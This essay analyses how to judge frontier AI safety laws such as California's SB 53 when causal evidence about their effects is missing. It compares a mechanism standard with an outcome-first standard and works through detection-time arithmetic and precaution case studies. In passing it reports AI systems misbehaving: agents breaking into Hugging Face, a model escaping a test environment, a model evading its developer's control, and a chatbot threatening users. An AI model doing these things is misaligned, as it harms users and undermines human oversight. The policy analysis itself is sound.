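# Judging frontier AI rules by their mechanisms or by their outcomes when causal evidence is missing

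## Two standards for judging a rule whose effects are unmeasured

Frontier AI rules are laws, codes and binding commitments for the developers of the most capable AI models. Most date from 2025 and 2026. Broadly, they require a small number of large companies to document how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish part of that documentation, and report serious incidents to a government office. Nobody has yet measured whether any of these requirements reduces harm.

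Legislators have to decide about these rules anyway. Suppose a member of the California legislature must vote in 2027 on whether to keep the state's law. The companies have published their documents, the state has opened a channel for incident reports, and no disaster of the kind the law describes has happened since it took effect. No such disaster happened before the law either, so the absence of one since then is almost no evidence about whether the law works.

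California is already considering changes to its AI safety law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The existing law did not cover that summer's break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 November the governor's office announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

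### The rules at issue

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill that he had vetoed the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs exceed. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

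Those large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outsiders took part. Every few months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to that office and may not retaliate against safety staff who raise certain concerns.

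"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

New York and Illinois have adopted laws much like this one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois follows "the same core regulatory template". New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*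 (2026), creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement there before they operate in the state.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That duty and the duty to publish a framework do not start until January 2028, so a legislator reviewing the law in 2027 will have little to examine beyond any incident reports.

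The European Union's AI Act is broader. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. All providers must document certain information about their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include weapons and cyberattacks, as in the American laws, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

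| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with severity, under the code of practice |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but the AI Office can test models |
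| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks, some of them voluntary or never enacted. All nine include four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The bills that became law were the more modest ones, close to what the industry was already doing, which makes them easier to pass and harder to evaluate.

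### Output, outcome, mechanism and causal evidence

Suppose a city orders landlords to fit smoke alarms in every flat. The rule's *output* is the activity and paperwork it produces, here the installed alarms and the certificates in the city's files. Its *outcome* is the harm or benefit it exists to affect, here deaths and injuries from fire. Its *mechanism* is the process by which it should change what people do and so reduce harm. In this case, smoke sets off the alarm, the noise wakes the tenants, and they get out. *Causal evidence* compares what happened under the rule with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second situation, so an evaluator needs a stand-in, such as a similar city that never passed the rule.

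A rule's output, mechanism and outcome often don't occur together. If the batteries are flat, the city has its output, installed alarms, but the mechanism doesn't work. If the alarm wakes everyone but the fire exit is locked, most of the mechanism works and people still die. If deaths fall because fewer tenants smoke, the outcome improves but the rule deserves no credit. In a single block of forty flats, decades might pass without a fatal fire whether or not anyone fitted an alarm, so counting deaths there would be a poor way to judge the rule.

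Frontier AI rules are more like the single block than the city. The output of SB 53 is easy to see, since anyone can read the published frameworks. The intended outcome is fewer incidents that kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, but in a normal year there are none. The legislature's findings in SB 53 give a rough idea of the mechanism. Timely incident reports should let the government monitor, assess and respond to emerging dangers, and publicity should make companies more accountable.

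According to the same findings, the major developers were voluntarily writing and publishing frameworks as good practice before the law required it, though the legislature objected that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The frameworks published in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what SB 53 achieved, because many of them would have existed anyway. An appraiser would have to look for changes the law caused, such as a company publishing a framework when it otherwise would not have, a section being more specific than it would have been, or a company keeping a commitment because breaking it had become illegal.

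SB 53 does not require anyone to assess whether harm has fallen or whether companies behave differently. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. The state's Department of Technology must also review each year whether three definitions, including "frontier model", still fit the technology, but that review concerns whom the law should cover.

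### What each standard asks

The *mechanism standard* is to keep a rule if an appraiser can observe, in practice, the steps by which it should work. Serious defenders of this standard require more than paperwork that is in order. In the smoke-alarm case, they would press the test buttons, run a drill at night, and ask what happened in last year's small kitchen fires. For an incident-reporting rule, they would want to see a company report something it would otherwise have kept to itself, an official read and understand the report, and somebody then act differently. The appraiser should list these steps before looking, since it is easy to find a working mechanism after the fact in whatever happened.

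Judging a rule by its mechanism has the advantage that an inspection can quickly show when the rule cannot work as intended, because one failed necessary step is enough. Finding that the steps work is weaker evidence. It shows that the rule could be reducing harm, but usually not whether the changed behaviour leads to fewer disasters. Defenders of this standard accept that limit, but argue that the vote will take place anyway and that partial evidence is better than none.

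The *outcome-first standard* is to adopt or keep a rule only once someone has shown that it improves outcomes. People can hold this standard without believing that unproven rules are useless. A credible comparison between states would be enough evidence, as would a change over time with the other explanations ruled out. The standard doesn't require a randomised trial, which no legislature could sensibly run on a handful of companies.

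People who judge rules by their outcomes put the burden of proof on whoever imposes the rule. In their view, plausible mechanisms have such a poor record that seeing one operate should not count for much, and the people best placed to describe a mechanism are often the ones who designed it. A rule that does nothing still takes up the time of safety engineers and officials, and it may persuade the public that someone has dealt with a danger when nobody has. Once it has an office, a budget and a compliance industry, it gets harder to repeal every year.

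Both camps would follow good causal evidence if they had it, and neither would keep a rule just because companies have filed the forms. They disagree about the default when causal evidence is missing. Under the mechanism standard, a rule passes provisionally if the steps in its mechanism are working, while under the outcome-first standard any rule without proof of its effects fails.

It also matters whether the vote is on adopting a rule or keeping one. California's large developers have already written their frameworks and the state has already built its reporting channel, so keeping SB 53 costs less than creating it did. Someone could reasonably apply the outcome-first standard to a new proposal and a looser one to an existing law. The risk is that ineffective rules survive this way, because each costs little to keep for another year.

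### The two errors

Any decision to keep or drop a rule can go wrong in two ways.

| Error | What it costs | Standard more prone to it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an ineffective rule | Compliance effort, false reassurance, less room for a better rule | Mechanism |
| Discarding a useful rule | The harm that the rule would have prevented | Outcome-first |

Suppose, as an invented example, that four of ten frontier AI rules reduce harm and six do nothing, and that it is too early for causal evidence on any of them. The outcome-first standard rejects all ten. This avoids keeping the six useless rules but loses the four useful ones. The standard doesn't work as a test in this situation because it rejects every rule, whether or not the rule reduces harm.

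Under the mechanism standard, suppose an appraiser can see the steps operating in three of the four useful rules and two of the six useless ones. The legislature keeps those five rules and wrongly drops one useful rule. That is three more useful rules and two more useless ones than it would keep under the outcome-first standard. If each useless rule costs $20 million a year, the mechanism standard does better as long as a useful rule is worth more than about $13 million a year after its own costs ($40 million divided by three).

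The result depends heavily on how often a useless rule appears to work. If that rate rises from two in six to five in six, each useful rule must be worth more than about $33 million a year. The $20 million figure is also uncertain, because a useless rule that blocks a better one could cost many times the compliance bill. That possible cost is the hardest part of the outcome-first case to quantify. But the law's definition of catastrophe starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion, so even a small cut in the chance of one can be worth a lot. A rule that lowered the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points would be worth $20 million a year.

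### The evidence dilemma

People who work on AI policy call the problem that produces these errors the "evidence dilemma." *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes it to the speed at which AI changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term but puts slightly more emphasis on the evidence, which emerges slowly and is hard to assess while capabilities grow quickly. Both reports warn that acting early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

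The second report carries some weight as a statement of common ground because governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. It describes the dilemma but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy pointed out in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. People still disagree about whether requiring evidence before regulating is prudent or merely causes delay.

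Both reports describe the dilemma mainly as one of acting before the risks are clear. A legislator whose law is already in force faces the related but separate problem of not knowing whether it works. Even if researchers established exactly how likely an AI-assisted biological attack was, that would show how valuable an effective rule would be, but not whether SB 53 was effective. Evidence about danger and evidence about remedies come from different kinds of study, so researchers can gather a great deal of the first without any of the second.

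Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a partial solution because it is meant to generate the evidence that policymakers lack. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the grounds for them, and it gives government bodies some power to check. On this reading, a law like SB 53 is meant both to reduce harm and to inform the next law, and the second should show results much sooner.

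The outcome-first standard has a problem when a rule is itself one of the main sources of evidence, because repealing it for lack of evidence would keep the legislature ignorant. But almost any reporting requirement can be defended as a source of information, so a rule judged only on that basis would rarely fail. The information should count in a rule's favor only if it is new, somebody in government reads it, and it could change a decision. An appraiser can check all of that within a year or two, well before anyone could say whether the rule had prevented a disaster.

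## What outcome evidence could be had, and what waiting for it costs

Before choosing between the two standards, an appraiser can estimate how long a rule's results would take to show. Insisting on outcome evidence is reasonable if it would take two years, but if it would take fifty, insisting on it is little different from rejecting the rule. The estimate depends on how often incidents happen without the rule, how often they would happen if the rule worked, and how many developers the rule covers.

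### How long the results would take

Let *a* be the number of incidents an average developer has in a year without the rule, and *b* the smaller number it has if the rule works. The appraiser watches for *T* developer-years (14 for seven developers over two years). If the rule does nothing, the expected number of incidents is *aT*. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical spread around the expected number, is the square root of that number, √(*aT*).

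Chance alone can produce a few quiet years, so the appraiser needs a cut-off, a count low enough to credit the rule. The usual convention lets luck mislead the appraiser only one time in twenty. That puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the expected count, at *aT* − 1.645√(*aT*). The appraiser also wants a good chance, say 80%, of noticing a rule that does work. For that, the cut-off has to sit 0.84 standard deviations above the count expected under a working rule, at *bT* + 0.84√(*bT*). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *T* gives:

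*T* = (1.645√*a* + 0.84√*b*)² / (*a* − *b*)²

Suppose each developer has a serious incident once every five years, so *a* is 0.2, and the rule halves that to 0.1. The top of the fraction is (0.736 + 0.266)², or about 1.00, and the bottom is 0.01. The appraiser needs 100 developer-years of data, which takes seven developers about 14 years. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates. All the rates are invented because nobody has a reliable count of serious incidents.

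| Incidents per developer per year without the rule | With a rule that halves them | Developer-years needed | Years with seven developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (near misses) | 1.5 | Under 7 | About 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 400 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 286 |

For any rule that halves incidents, the formula comes to roughly 20 divided by *a*. The appraiser has to wait until about 20 incidents would have happened without the rule, and can then credit the rule if 12 or fewer actually happened. The last row is closest to the purpose of SB 53. Its rate of 0.01 means one catastrophe every 14 years across all seven companies. Even at that frightening rate, the evidence would take almost three centuries to arrive.

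These figures also describe a favorable case for the outcome-first standard. They assume that the appraiser knows the old rate exactly. An appraiser who had to estimate it from past records would need about twice as many developer-years after the rule, and an equal number before it. The figures assume a large effect as well. It would take 64 years to show that a rule had cut incidents from 0.2 to 0.15, a reduction that would please most regulators. Incidents may not be independent either, since one flaw in software that several companies share could affect all of them in the same week.

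Covering more companies would produce an answer sooner, but at a rate of 0.2, getting one in two years would take 50 developers. Evaluators usually deal with small numbers by comparing against similar places without the rule. That is difficult here because much the same companies fall under the laws of California, New York and the EU, and a company that improves its testing to satisfy California has probably improved it for everyone.

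Random assignment would not solve the problem either. Suppose a legislature could pick three of the seven developers by lot and bind only those. There are 35 ways to pick three from seven, so even if the rule had no effect, all three bound developers would do better than all four others one time in 35, or about 3% of the time. The chance of a result at least as good as the next best one is 2 in 35, or about 6%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. The trial could therefore show a statistically significant benefit only if every bound developer did better than every unbound one.

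### Why near misses do not settle it

Counting near misses, the first row of the table, seems to avoid the long wait for outcome evidence. Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a model gets out of its test environment but staff notice and shut it down. If they happen a few times a year at each company, the effect of a rule that halves them should be visible in about a year.

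A reporting rule changes the share of incidents that staff record as well as the number that occur. Suppose that real near misses fall from 3 to 1.5 per developer per year, but staff recorded one in five of them before the rule and record four in five afterwards. The recorded rate rises from 0.6 to 1.2, so an appraiser who trusted the records would conclude that the rule had doubled the danger, when the danger had actually halved. Records can also show a false improvement. If company lawyers settle on a narrower reading of "incident" and the recorded share drops from four in five to two in five, the count halves even if just as many near misses occur.

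Collecting more reports doesn't show how many events go unrecorded. A recorded rate of 1.2 fits 1.5 real events with four-fifths recorded, 3 with two-fifths, or 6 with one-fifth. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains the same problem with counts of disease, where more observations of the same kind cannot separate how many people are infected from how many infections doctors detect. An appraiser would need an outside estimate of the recorded share. One source might be incidents that a victim or a security firm discovered independently, which the appraiser could look for in the developer's own records. With a handful of such incidents a year, the estimate would be rough.

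There is good reason to expect companies to under-record problems before a rule requires records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may be used against them in court. Companies that follow such advice keep few records until the law requires more, so any comparison with the years before the rule starts from a count of problems that is too low.

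The models also change while the appraiser is counting outcomes. In September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier AI bill, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that study, listed what had changed in the nine months since. Developers had learned to improve models by giving them more computing power while they work on an answer. Agents could carry out tasks on websites with little supervision. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

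If more capable agents do three times as much work, near misses might rise from 3 per developer to 9 without any rule. A rule that halved them would leave 4.5, so the record would still show a 50% increase. Dividing by the amount of use would help a little, but a day-long agent task and a chatbot question are not comparable units. Even a real fall in near misses might not mean fewer disasters, because the ordinary slips that make up most of the count may have different causes from the rare event that kills fifty people.

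### The case for insisting on outcomes anyway

Defenders of the outcome-first standard can accept all of this arithmetic. They argue that people are bad at telling which policies work, and no better at it when a policy's effects are hard to measure.

Education research supplies some of the best arguments for this view. In *Randomized Experiments in Education*, Cook, a social scientist at Northwestern University, asked why randomised experiments were so rare in American education, even though nobody had seriously evaluated most of the reforms on offer. Cook explains that random assignment is attractive because the equivalent of a coin toss decides who gets the new programme, so the two groups start out alike on average. The group without the programme shows what would have happened to the other group, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the programme.

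A trial can measure a programme's effect without a theory of how the programme works. Cook compares this to a recipe, in which the evaluator lists the ingredients, applies the whole package and sees what comes out. A trial could show that smaller classes raise test scores without showing whether the reason was better discipline, more attention from the teacher or something nobody had thought of. The evaluator can be completely wrong about the mechanism and still be right about the effect, but when someone judges a rule by its mechanism, a mistake about the mechanism can make the judgement wrong.

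Cook also gives an example of a programme judged without a fair comparison. The School Development Program, a school reform founded by James Comer, began some thirty years before Cook wrote, and federal legislation cited it as proven effective. At that point the evidence consisted of testimony, studies by the programme's own staff and one series of results over time. The series came from a place where a court had ordered the programme and a cut of about 40% in class sizes at the same time, so nobody could tell which had helped. An appraiser of SB 53 faces much the same problem, because the law arrived while companies were improving their safety work for their own reasons.

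Cook's chapter *The false choice between theory-based evaluation and experimentation* (2000) examines the closest relative of the mechanism standard. In theory-based evaluation, evaluators write down how a programme should work and then test each link. Cook values this method for planning programmes and as a companion to experiments, but rejects it as a substitute for them. In the earlier smoke alarm example, an inspector may watch the alarm sound and the tenants leave, and still not know whether they would have smelled the smoke and left anyway.

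Cook, Hunt and Murphy (2000), in *Comer's School Development Program in Chicago*, examined both a programme's theory and a counterfactual, which is better than examining either alone. They followed 10 inner-city schools with the programme for four years alongside nine comparison schools picked at random from those without it, and tracked the steps between the programme and its outcomes. The programme schools carried out more of its details than the comparison schools did, though not all of them faithfully. By the last two years, students and teachers rated the programme schools' academic climate as improved relative to the comparison schools.

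Cook's case for experiments may apply only partly to frontier AI rules. Cook argues that experiments should be done in schools if they can be, and criticizes evaluators who had thousands of schools available and chose other methods. A legislator regulating seven companies is not in that position. Cook also concedes that experiments suit simple, sharply defined questions, that a single one rarely gives a definitive answer, and that the old kind, which measured only inputs and results, should end. An experiment's results also may not hold elsewhere. After a trial in Tennessee found benefits from smaller classes, California cut class sizes too, but had to hire inexperienced teachers and put some pupils in unsuitable buildings.

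Two of the warnings still hold. Seeing the steps of a mechanism operate doesn't show what would have happened without the rule, and acting on a wrong causal conclusion can do harm. But these warnings don't justify waiting for near-certainty by default. Cook quotes a letter to *The New York Times* complaining that postponing change until researchers are nearly certain is itself a value judgement in favor of the status quo. Cook's replies to the other objections are mostly convincing, but Cook has no real reply to this one, at least for cases in which certainty is impossible.

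An appraiser can sometimes test a rule's mechanism without a comparison group, much as a detective looks for traces that only one suspect would have left. The theory behind the rule must be precise enough to predict such traces, which is a lot to ask of most policy theories, and the records must be good enough to find them.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Demands for evidence were common in American AI policy around the time of the SB 1047 veto, and Casper and colleagues collect several. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A few months later, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should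 keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Governor Newsom as saying around the time of his veto that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. This fits his reasons for the veto only if evidence short of a catastrophe can count, and he did not specify in the veto what that evidence would be.

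All of these demands are for proof that the danger is real, not that a remedy works. People on both sides have tended to conflate the two questions, which makes the outcome-first standard seem to have more support than it does. Someone who wants evidence of danger before regulating may be quite willing to accept unproven remedies once they have that evidence.

Casper and colleagues, three AI researchers, begin their reply by claiming that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure also get studied more than harms that aren't. And a run of safe years proves little about safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

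They then print three statements with the subject blanked out, each arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify action, and invite the reader to guess the source, which is quite hard. One came from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and the third from Lofgren's letter on SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company deny the danger of smoking. Green later concluded that a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for delay.

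The comparison can't show that someone is stalling, because a person who sincerely thought the evidence was thin would use the same words. The examples also come from disputes in which the danger turned out to be real, so they can't be used to estimate how often such doubts are wrong. Green's "always" is an exaggeration, because demanding proof would have been sensible in the case of the School Development Program.

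The industries also differ. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) repeats the tobacco argument for a general audience but notes that some leading figures in AI talk openly about the risks of their own products. Hiscott adds the cynical reading that such talk makes them look like the only people who can solve the problem. Bommasani and colleagues also use tobacco and oil as case studies, but say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share those companies' motives.

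Another difference between tobacco and frontier AI favors acting. Outcome data on tobacco was abundant because millions of people smoked and many of them got lung cancer, and delay was possible only because the industry worked hard to confuse matters. With frontier AI, the detection times above would be just as long if every company were perfectly honest. Waiting for proof in 1965 was a mistake because the evidence was already accumulating, but no comparable evidence is on its way about whether SB 53 prevents catastrophes.

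Casper and colleagues' main argument, which doesn't depend on history, separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen process rules, including incident reporting. Most of SB 53 consists of process rules.

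They call the downside "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. Their example is a requirement to register large models with the government, where the worst they foresee is that some companies do more paperwork than intended. That seems about right for registration, but it is less convincing for a whole regime of frameworks, summaries and reports. They leave out false reassurance and the chance that a weak rule takes the place of a better one, which are the harms that most worry people who put outcomes first. Their own legal guidance also points to a problem. Engineers who know that a regulator will read their documents may well write less, or write more carefully, and a duty to keep documents doesn't force anyone to be candid in them.

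In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policy should rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard, a position often contrasted with that of Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague to act on, and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The omission is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

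The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and four of those co-authors also worked on the California report, which recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside testers and a system for reporting harmful events. Bommasani and colleagues justify these measures partly as ways of producing evidence, much as Casper and colleagues do. They also count historical comparisons, modelling and deliberate attempts to make systems fail as evidence. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

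That answers Lofgren and Casado well, but mostly on the question of danger. The distinction between more and less committal policy also doesn't establish when a cheap rule deserves to be kept for another five years. Both groups argue persuasively for starting evidence-gathering rules without proof of benefit, but say little about when to end them.

### How often precaution turns out to be a mistake

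The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of cases in which early warnings proved right. Such cases matter because acting before the evidence is in would be a poor habit if most early warnings were wrong. The report describes a clear warning about asbestos in 1898, one in 1974 about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and about a dozen other hazards that governments could have tackled sooner. The agency observes that the costs of prevention are tangible, immediate and borne by identifiable people, while the harm from failing to act is spread out and arrives later, so politicians feel the costs of prevention more.

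Every case in that volume was a warning that governments ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, unnecessary regulation, but received none that they thought suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* compiled 88 cases that somebody had called unnecessary regulations, drawn from the literature and from interviews with experts in industry and elsewhere. The work first appeared in a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

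They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if a government had acted on a suspected risk, with anything from a label to a ban, and later science showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific panels, then national ones, then the research literature. Four of the 88 cases met this test.

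| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still undecided | 32 |
| Nobody ever regulated it | 11 |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk would create or did create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were a 1971 US decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return with the same force, the labelling of the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, US regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the swine flu programme of 1976.

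Swine flu is the most instructive of these because acting did real damage. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was turning up more often among the vaccinated. By mid-December, 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths had been reported. The epidemic never came, and the federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, followed by another $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

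Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figure of four false alarms in 88 cases is easy to misread, because the cases are a sample of complaints about precautionary rules rather than of the rules themselves. A few authors hostile to regulation supplied most of them. More than a quarter appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), published by the American Council on Science and Health, which describes its mission as separating proven risks from unfounded scares. If critics put forward their best examples, the true rate of false alarms could be lower than the sample suggests. But the sample also leaves out pointless rules that nobody complained about, so the true rate could instead be higher.

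The definition matters even more, because showing with high confidence that something is harmless is very difficult. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The 32 undecided cases therefore count against the critics. Excluding the 24 cases that Hansen and Tickner left out for other reasons, 64 remain. If every undecided risk turned out to be real, the share of false alarms would be 4 in 64, or 6%. If none did, it would be 36 in 64, or 56%. The evidence doesn't narrow this range much further.

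Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, doubted even the 28 cases in the "real" category. Cox thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but found that the original article sometimes treated a risk as real on weak grounds, such as a disputed statistical association or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption about exposure. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by the overall pattern.

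The sociologist Allan Mazur found a higher rate of false alarms when he reviewed 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, late enough for the science to have settled in most of them. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in the magazine *Resources*, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. That is a false-alarm rate of 42%, about nine times what 4 in 88 seems to imply. The two figures measure different things, because Mazur counted warnings rather than regulations, and Hansen and Tickner drew some of their own cases from him. But his figure is a better guide to how often an early public alarm is wrong, because he didn't start from a list of alleged false alarms.

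Neither Hansen and Tickner's count nor Mazur's measures how often rules fail to work, so neither can supply the proportion of useless rules among frontier AI laws. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real hazard because sulphur and nitrogen pollution harmed certain forests, which would be true even if every regulation against that pollution had been useless. Their evidence does weaken the claim that precaution usually targets hazards that aren't real.

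### What the wait would cost

We can also use the detection formula to estimate the harm from waiting. At a starting rate of 0.2 serious incidents per developer per year, seven developers would have about 20 incidents in the 14 years needed to show that a rule halves them, and about 10 with the rule in force. A legislature that waited that long would accept about ten extra incidents if the rule does halve them. If every legislature waited, there would be no evidence at all, because it has to come from developers subject to the rule.

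Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rule has a four in ten chance of working and costs $20 million a year. Over about 14 years it costs about $286 million and prevents, on average, four incidents. Acting now is then better on average than waiting if each incident does more than about $71 million of damage. CSIS found that the frontier AI laws that passed were close to what the industry was already doing, so $20 million a year may well be too high.

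For rare catastrophes, the rule's costs and expected benefits are closer. At a rate of 0.01 catastrophes per company per year, the seven companies together would have 0.07 a year. If the rule has a four in ten chance of working, and would prevent half of them if it worked, it would prevent an expected 0.014 a year. To justify $20 million a year, each catastrophe would have to cost about $1.4 billion, counting lives as well as property. That is somewhat above SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe and well below the harm a serious biological attack would do. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, and how likely the rule is to work. Counting catastrophes for three centuries would help estimate the last two, but an appraiser who has to advise a legislature in 2027 needs some other way to estimate whether the rule works.

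## Writing down how a rule is supposed to work

Someone who cannot wait for a rule's outcomes can check the steps that should lead to them, but somebody has to write those steps down first. California's legislature required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it did not spell out the steps by which a published framework would prevent a disaster.

Evaluators call a written account of those steps a *theory of change*. Carol Weiss, a Harvard education professor, strongly influenced theory-based evaluation, the link-by-link testing that Cook rejects as a substitute for experiments, and recommended it in a 1972 textbook. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), she argues that every policy is in a sense a theory, since it amounts to a prediction that if the government does A, B will follow.

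### From a duty to a chain of steps

Weiss's example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme is expected to get them jobs by teaching them skills and good working habits, and Weiss breaks this prediction into fifteen steps. Young people have to hear about the training, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to turn up and teach well. Jobs have to exist in the right trades, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. If each step worked for nine in ten of the people who reached it, only about one in five would complete all fifteen (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). That helps explain why, as Weiss reports, even the best programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

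The framework duty also needs its mechanism written down. In simple terms, the legal duty is supposed to lead to compliance, compliance to change a decision inside the developer, and that change to lower risk and, in the end, reduce harm.

| Link | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to compliance | The company makes commitments specific enough to follow, and follows them | Vague wording; no official who checks; a company that rewrites a commitment once it becomes inconvenient |
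| Compliance to changed decision | Following the framework leads someone to delay, restrict or alter a model | A framework that only describes what the company did already; test results that arrive after the launch |
| Changed decision to lower risk | The delay or safeguard deals with the actual danger | Tests that miss a dangerous ability; a safeguard that users can easily get around |
| Lower risk to less harm | People who want to cause harm have no equally good alternative | A comparable model from another developer without the safeguard |

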